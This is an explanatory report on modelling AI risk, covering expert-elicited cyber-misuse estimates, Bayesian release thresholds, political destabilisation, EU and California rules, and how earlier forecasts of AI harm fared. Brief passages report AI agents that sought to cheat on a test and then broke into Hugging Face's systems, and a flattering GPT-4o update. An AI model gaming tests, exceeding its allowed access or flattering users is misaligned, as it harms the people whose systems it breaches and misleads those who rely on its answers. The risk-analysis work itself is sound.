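Some of the factors in a risk model are likely to be correlated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But most current risk models treat their factors as independent, because estimating the links between them takes so much work. A model with five factors has 10 pairs to estimate, and a model with ten has 45.

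The six-step method captures part of the correlation between values by taking all the values in one draw from the same expert, who may be pessimistic about everything. But it doesn't model how more groups would probably attempt an attack as success became more likely. The simulation also includes experts' uncertainty about average losses but not the variation in losses between attacks, so Murray and colleagues think it probably underestimates the risk where a few rare attacks do most of the damage.

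### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs' fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. It used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software faults.

AI with the capabilities available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateurs' emails. An AI able to do every task in both benchmarks would increase the damage further. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, which suggests that AI could make attacks both more frequent and more effective.

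However, the count of seven deserves little weight. The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted. These experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates by playing five invented experts with different backgrounds.

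Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high.

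AI seemed to reduce the damage in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the team thinks part of the reduction comes from the estimation method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some very costly outcomes and so lowered the average.

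People made mistakes too. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The study assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards on a model and that defenders don't respond, both of which make the risk look higher. But its nine scenarios leave out many kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope instead that publishing the numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

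Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models of the same risk and comparing them. One model might estimate the yearly damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, but in both, training staff could prevent more damage than filtering emails. That agreement would be enough to choose between the two defences, but not to declare an AI system safe, because scenarios that nobody modelled could still be dangerous.

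### Bands and thresholds

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, relying less on scenarios chosen in advance. Jackson and colleagues say that assessors systematically examine an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its tools and access let it do, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace pathways forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible.

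Assessors can notice more harms by working both forwards from what a system can do and backwards from how an institution could fail. Someone who starts from a chatbot's ability to write legal prose may think only of better letters of appeal, but someone who starts from a court that misses its deadlines will ask what could multiply the number of filings, and may identify the same chatbot as a possible cause.

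To estimate the likelihood of harm, assessors multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. For example, 90%, 20% and 5% give 0.9%. The assessors then place the result in a broad band, such as 0.1% to 1%, to avoid false precision. A small change can still move a result near the edge of a band into the next one. If the chance of misuse were 25%, the result would be 1.1%, in the next band up. The formula also covers only misuse, so it doesn't fit cases where people use a chatbot in good faith. Murray and colleagues find the approach systematic but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

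Another proposal, from a team also led by Jackson, uses a Bayesian network to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which a government or company should act. In an invented example, a regulator blocks any AI model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack above 1%. The regulator estimates a 10% chance that a new model is capable enough to help with such an attack. The yearly chance of an attack is 5% if the model is capable and 0.3% if it isn't, which gives 0.77% overall, so the regulator allows the release.

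The model then passes a hacking test that 90% of capable models and 20% of other models pass. The probability that it is capable rises to 33%, the yearly chance of an attack rises to almost 1.9%, and the regulator blocks the release. But if a capable model carried a 2% yearly chance of an attack instead of 5%, the overall chance would be below 0.9% and the regulator would allow the release. The decision therefore depends on a figure nobody can measure in advance. Large networks also need many figures, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities.

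Most of the quantitative work concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar threats. Halstead and Righetti, for example, have estimated how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if AI enabled more science students to make a dangerous pathogen. Such threats have an identifiable attacker and a recognisable moment of harm. There are also records of cyberattacks, and Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real incidents to study where AI makes attacks cheaper. Political destabilisation often has no identifiable attacker, no recognisable moment of harm and no comparable records.

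### Trying the method on political destabilisation

Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption to the labour market. An attempt to apply it to an overloaded tribunal shows its limits.

The first steps in modelling a harm are manageable. Suppose an agency rejects 200,000 benefit claims a year and 5% of the claimants, or 10,000, appeal. If chatbots raise that share to 15%, the tribunal receives 30,000 appeals. If it can hear only 20,000 a year, it ends the first year with a backlog of 10,000. Analysts could put ranges on these figures and run a simulation that models claimants instead of criminals.

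The backlog can also create work that adds to it. Suppose every 100 delayed cases lead to 50 complaints that each take as much work as an appeal, and delays to those complaints lead to more complaints in the same proportion. The backlog then grows to 20,000, as in the cascades of failures described earlier. A standard Bayesian network can't represent such a loop, because its arrows must never lead back to where they started. Analysts can work around this by drawing a copy of the network for each month, so that one month's backlog affects the next month's filings, but then they need many more estimates.

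*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways from hazards to harms but doesn't quantify them. Chin gives political instability after mass unemployment as an example of a second-order risk, one that arises from the consequences of an earlier effect, and notes that researchers often neglect such risks. For pathways with feedback loops, he recommends STPA, a hazard analysis method from safety engineering that also doesn't produce numbers.

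Political harms are also hard to model because they have no agreed unit of loss. The cyber study measures all damage in dollars, but people disagree about what dollar value to put on a disputed election or an ignored court order. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. One would shorten the expected backlog by 5,000 cases, and the other would cut the chance of a disputed election from 3% to 2%. The second is better only if preventing a disputed election is worth more than clearing 500,000 delayed cases. Analysts can calculate that exchange rate, but whether to accept it is a political judgement. They could instead report separate figures for lost state capacity, disputed results, violence and weakened checks on rulers, but then they would have no total to compare with other risks.

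The baseline is uncertain too. Criminals launch cyberattacks on companies every day, but seriously disputed national elections are rare in most democracies. If a country has held 20 elections without one, the true chance per election could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. An analyst who predicted that AI would double the chance from 2% to 4% would have little evidence for either number. Adding elections from other countries would help, but those countries have different courts, parties and media. Even for cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues expect reliable baselines to become harder to find as attackers come to use AI routinely.

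Finally, people may react to the forecast itself, as Jedlička argues about fears of disempowerment. Suppose the chance of a disputed election is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. Officials prepare more when a forecast is more alarming, so every 10 percentage points in the forecast lower the real chance by 5 points. If analysts announce 40%, the real chance falls to 20%, and the forecast looks far too high even though it was useful. The only forecast that would stay correct after publication is about 27%. But a forecast might also increase the danger by giving the losing candidate an excuse to reject the result. To publish an accurate number, analysts would have to know which reaction will be stronger.

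### Simulations, exercises and warning indicators

Agent-based simulation models feedback more directly. The programmer gives many simulated people rules of behaviour and lets them react to each other. Joshua Epstein's 2002 model of civil violence is a well-known political example. It is not about AI, but it shows what the method can add.

Each simulated citizen has a level of hardship H and a reluctance to take risks R, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. All citizens have the same view of the government's legitimacy, L. A citizen rebels if

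H(1 − L) − RP > 0.1,

where P is the citizen's estimate of the chance of arrest. The first term is the citizen's grievance, and the second is the deterrent effect of arrest. The chance of arrest is P = 1 − e^(−2.3C/A), where C is the number of police officers within sight and A is the number of rebels within sight, counting the citizen as one. Citizens and police move around a grid, and the police arrest rebels they find.

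A citizen with H = 0.9 and R = 0.3 under a government with L = 0.7 has a grievance of 0.27. If the citizen sees one officer and no other rebels, the chance of arrest is 90% and the deterrent is also 0.27, so the citizen stays quiet. If five others are already rebelling nearby, the chance of arrest falls to about 32% and the deterrent to about 0.1, so the citizen joins them. This makes rebellion safer for the next person, so a calm population can quickly become violent.

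In Epstein's simulations, a sudden fall in legitimacy caused a large outbreak of rebellion. A gradual fall didn't, even when it was larger overall, because the police could arrest new rebels one at a time. How fast legitimacy falls could therefore matter more than how far it falls, and an analyst who only multiplied yearly probabilities would miss this. But the result follows from rules that Epstein chose. To apply the model to AI, researchers would need to know how much AI use changes hardship or legitimacy, and they can't learn that from the existing evidence on persuasion and overloaded agencies.

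Scenario exercises test how real people respond. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which officials dealt with an imaginary flu pandemic. It exposed confusion about which agency was in charge and a shortage of medical supplies, and both problems reappeared when Covid-19 arrived the next year.

An election office could hold a similar exercise in which it receives a convincing fake video and 500 claims of fraud on the same evening. Staff might discover that nobody has the authority to issue a correction after office hours. The exercise can't estimate how likely such a crisis is, and it covers only situations the organisers have thought of. It also helps only if someone fixes the problems it reveals.

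Warning indicators are measurements officials watch for early signs of trouble, such as the number of fraud claims still unanswered when an election result is due. Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 80% of crises but also in 10% of years without one. If crises happen in 2% of years, only about one warning in seven precedes a crisis. That may be enough to justify hiring temporary staff, but not postponing an election.

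Some crises may give almost no measurable warning. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on. Everyone ends up rioting. If the second person instead waits until two others are rioting, only the first person riots. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds.

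### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, companies can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The Code calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. Modelling a risk means using a structured process to work out the pathways through which an AI model could cause it.

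According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. A definition would be hard to write because experts have not agreed on the best methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. The duty to describe pathways is therefore clearer than any duty to assign them particular numbers.

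The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. An AI influence campaign could count as harmful manipulation, but a flood of honest appeals to a tribunal fits none of them. Chin notes that the Code also lists features that companies should consider when they select risks, including cascading effects and harm that is difficult to reverse. A company could use these features to justify modelling a wider range of political harms.

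California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law covers catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A government that ignores its courts could do great harm without reaching either threshold.

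Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. The median score for analysing and evaluating risks was 17%, and a company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have reached only 39%. The scores cover what companies had written down by 2025, not what they do in private. They also reflect the view of good risk management at SaferAI, where the whole team worked. But no company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. That gap would matter under almost any standard, because without such a limit, a company can't decide whether to release a model even if it has an accurate estimate of the risk.

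## How well have predictions of AI harm held up?

A company needs some reason to trust its estimates of risk before it can enforce a limit on that risk. Insurers can check a flood model against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check models of catastrophic harm from AI this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the models are meant to help prevent them.

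Even a long period without a rare event is only weak evidence about its probability. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 1% and another puts it at 5%. The chance of 20 years without an attack is 82% under the first model and 36% under the second, so 20 such years would favour the first by only a little over two to one. Ruling out the 5% estimate at the usual 95% confidence level would take 59 years without an attack.

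Diffuse harms are hard to attribute to AI. Courts, for example, can count many delayed cases, but they can't tell how many of the delays AI caused.

### Testing a model without a catastrophe

Analysts can backtest a model by running it on past years and comparing its results with the records. Cyberattacks offer some of the best data, but even these are poor. Organisations report attacks selectively, and many reports don't describe the tools used. Public lists of software faults typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of damage also vary widely. If a model puts last year's damage at €50 million, and two other sources put it at €30 million and €300 million, the backtest can't show whether the model is roughly right or too low by a factor of six.

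Backtesting is even riskier when AI supplies the estimates, as it did for most of the cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that when AI forecasters are tested on questions with known answers, those answers often leak to them. If a language model is asked to "predict" the attacks of 2024, for example, its training data may already describe them.

The baseline for measuring uplift will also disappear as attackers build AI into their ordinary tools. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may then have to run experiments comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

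Another test is calibration. If an expert is well calibrated, about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen. Checking this takes many questions with known answers, so we can check forecasts of next year's test scores but not forecasts of catastrophes.

Analysts can also compare several models of the same risk. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those with better track records, but models of AI catastrophe have no track records. Agreement between them should raise confidence only if they are independent. Two teams that consult the same experts, or the same chatbot, may agree because they share a mistake.

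Finally, analysts can change one input at a time. If doubling the number of attackers barely changes the result, an error in that number matters little. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, but the checks show where better evidence would help most.

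### What researchers expected in 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within the next five years, up to early 2023. They argued that AI would reduce the labour an attack requires, so more people could carry out attacks, they could attack more often, and more targets would be worth the effort. Their scenarios cover hacking, physical attacks such as drone swarms, and politics. The political scenarios are the easiest to compare with later events.

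| Scenario from 2018 | What happened | Was the mechanism right? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake videos of leaders | A fake video of Ukraine's president calling for surrender appeared in March 2022 | Partly; it was crude and people quickly recognised it |
| Impersonation with synthetic voices | Voters in New Hampshire received calls in a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice in January 2024 | Yes, though almost a year late |
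| Automated surveillance that suppresses dissent | Facial recognition reduced unrest in parts of China | Yes |
| Personalised disinformation that sways voters | No one has shown that it changed a national result | Doubtful; tailoring added little in most experiments |
| Bots that swamp information channels | AI-written requests flooded public agencies | Only in part; most of the senders meant no harm |

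The last row matters most for policy. Brundage and colleagues were right that cheap labour would overwhelm people who have to read things, but they expected attackers to be responsible and deliberately excluded threats that arise when people who mean no harm affect one another. Catching attackers would do little for a court whose backlog comes from honest claimants. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't fit their account either, because nobody had told the AI agents to break into the company's systems, though they did so much as in the hacking scenarios.

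This scoring is generous, because the group gave no probabilities for its scenarios and said they were not "definitive forecasts". It expected such attacks only if defences were inadequate, so an attack would confirm the prediction, but a lack of attacks could mean that the defences had worked. The deadline is also unclear. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, described rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over the next decade, so that prediction runs until 2028.

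Some predictions are hard to score even when they have a clear deadline. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. At the time of writing, the researchers knew of no publicly documented case, but they noted that an AI's phishing emails may be hard to tell from a person's.

### Accident scenarios from 2021

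In *AI Accidents* (July 2021), Arnold and Toner described 12 fictional accidents. Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. They expected many accidents like these "in the coming years", though not these exact events.

They distinguished three kinds of failure. In a robustness failure, a system encounters a situation it can't handle. In one scenario, driverless taxis mistake a singer's face on bus adverts for a pedestrian and brake suddenly, causing thousands of collisions. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal that differs from what people wanted. In another scenario, a factory program told to minimise outages on the packaging line destroys the machines that supply it, so that the line never starts. In an assurance failure, people can't monitor or control the system well enough.

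Later events fit these mechanisms fairly well. Waymo's cars held up traffic during the San Francisco power cut because one flaw affected a whole fleet, as in the taxi scenario. However, the cars were waiting for human confirmation and hadn't misidentified an object. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a specification failure, since users' approval turned out to be a poor measure of how good an answer was.

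The attack on Hugging Face also began with agents that looked for ways to cheat on a test. Arnold and Toner had hoped that testing would catch most failures of this kind before they could do harm in the real world, but this one did harm during the test.

Their success is less impressive than it looks, because they based most of the scenarios on real incidents. The real cases that came later also did far less damage than the fictional accidents, several of which kill more than a hundred people. However, slower harms may have gone unnoticed. In one scenario, a skin-cancer app works badly on dark skin, and researchers discover this only years later, from a rise in late diagnoses. The prediction of "many" accidents can hardly be proved wrong, because it includes no number or date.

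### Amateurs in the laboratory

When the final harm is too rare to count, researchers can test a step that leads to it. Many experts feared that AI would give amateurs the practical skills to make a dangerous virus. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

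In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
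| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The predictions were wrong about both the outcome and the mechanism for the AI models of mid-2025, which did not measurably help novices to complete the work. The 5.2% success rate represents about four people, whereas 27% would have been about 21. The trial is strong evidence against the median forecast, but it is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Newer models might also do better. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

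The trial measured only laboratory skill, but Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense because the question also covered accidental laboratory leaks and attacks by trained biologists.

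### How experts have done on AI progress

Experts have more often underestimated AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a tournament that the institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its questions included progress on three AI benchmarks and the date by which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that followed a 9.7% chance, and experts in the field had given it 24.6%. The participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

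More recent panels have also been too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that 33% was only five problems out of 15, so a few lucky solutions could change the score a lot.

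In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey ended.

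Some predictions have held up. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on 38 short-term questions had no clear relationship with their beliefs about long-term risk, so identifying the most accurate forecasters does little to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Individual participants also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

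Errors in predicting what AI can do lead to errors in estimating harm, because the chance of harm depends on those abilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that when researchers gave the test to existing models, OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists.

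Suppose an expert accepts both risk figures but gives only a 10% chance that AI has this ability. Her overall estimate is 0.42% (0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.5%). If AI already has the ability, the risk is 1.5% by the figures she accepts. Her estimate was less than a third of that, even though she made no mistake about epidemics.

The laboratory trial suggests that the 1.5% estimate may be too high, because an AI can answer virologists' questions without enabling a novice to do the work. If forecasters underestimate AI's abilities but overestimate their practical effect, the two errors can partly cancel out. An estimate that is accurate for this reason gives little reason to trust the next one.

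### When a warning prevents the harm

The forecasters' expectations gave the novices in the trial no reason to work differently. Outside a laboratory, people may respond to a prediction in ways that make it look wrong.

Suppose an analyst correctly tells 100 public agencies that each has a 30% chance of a serious backlog next year if it does nothing. Eighty of them hire temporary staff, which cuts their risk to 5%, and 20 ignore the warning. On average, four of the 80 and six of the 20 end up with a backlog. The total is 10, not the 30 the analyst seemed to predict, so the warning looks three times too high even though it prevented 20 backlogs. A rival who had said 10% would look well calibrated, but if the agencies had believed the rival and done nothing, 30 would have had backlogs.

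In this example, the agencies that ignored the warning show that the analyst was right, because six out of 20 is 30%. Real agencies might ignore a warning because they have staff to spare, which would make the comparison unfair. It is better to warn a randomly chosen half of the agencies first, or to give two forecasts, such as 30% without extra staff and 5% with them. Brundage and colleagues similarly made their predictions conditional, but gave no numbers and didn't define what counts as an adequate defence.

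Forecasters can also use this argument to excuse a false alarm. Engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, so people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. A forecaster who claims to have prevented a harm should be able to say who acted on the warning and how that reduced the risk.

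### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Better forecasting can ease this dilemma but not remove it.

Arnold and Toner similarly warn that it will be too late to address accidents once AI is everywhere. They expect that some AI models from 2020 could still be in use decades later, just as airlines and stock exchanges still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

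AI could make the dilemma worse, because its effects may not become clearer with time. Once nearly every claimant and every attacker uses AI, researchers will have almost nobody to compare them with. The best time to measure the effects may be while some agencies or companies use AI and similar ones don't.

Some AI systems are easier to change than the dilemma suggests. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because the model ran on the company's computers, but it couldn't have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after finding a mistake, which requires less foresight than choosing the right one at the start.

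### What the models can still do

Given this record, exact probabilities of harm are a weak basis for declaring an AI system safe. Jackson and colleagues add that many models may give only a lower limit on risk, because they cover a small share of the possible scenarios. A model can still help with decisions that don't depend on the exact number.

One such use is to rank the pathways to harm. Suppose a model estimates that fraudulent emails cause €60 million of damage a year and unrepaired software causes €20 million. If AI is more capable than the analysts thought and both figures are three times too low, emails are still the larger problem. But if only the software figure is wrong, and the true damage is €80 million, the ranking changes. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the main uncertainty affects every pathway similarly. Uncertainty about AI's abilities may often have this effect,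 since those abilities tend to improve together.

Theoretical models can also help analysts find bottlenecks. An analyst who breaks virus-making into steps can see that practical laboratory work might stop a novice even if AI supplies all the information. Researchers can test that claim in a trial and repeat the trial when better AI systems appear, which they can't do with a single estimate of the chance of an epidemic.

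Analysts can use the same steps to decide what to monitor. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revising the model when an assumption fails. A much more capable AI or a new kind of attack should also prompt a revision. For an overloaded tribunal, the list might include the share of claimants who appeal and the number of cases each judge can finish. Reviews at fixed dates can come too late. Analysts who waited until 2030 to check whether AI could match the virologists would be about five years late.
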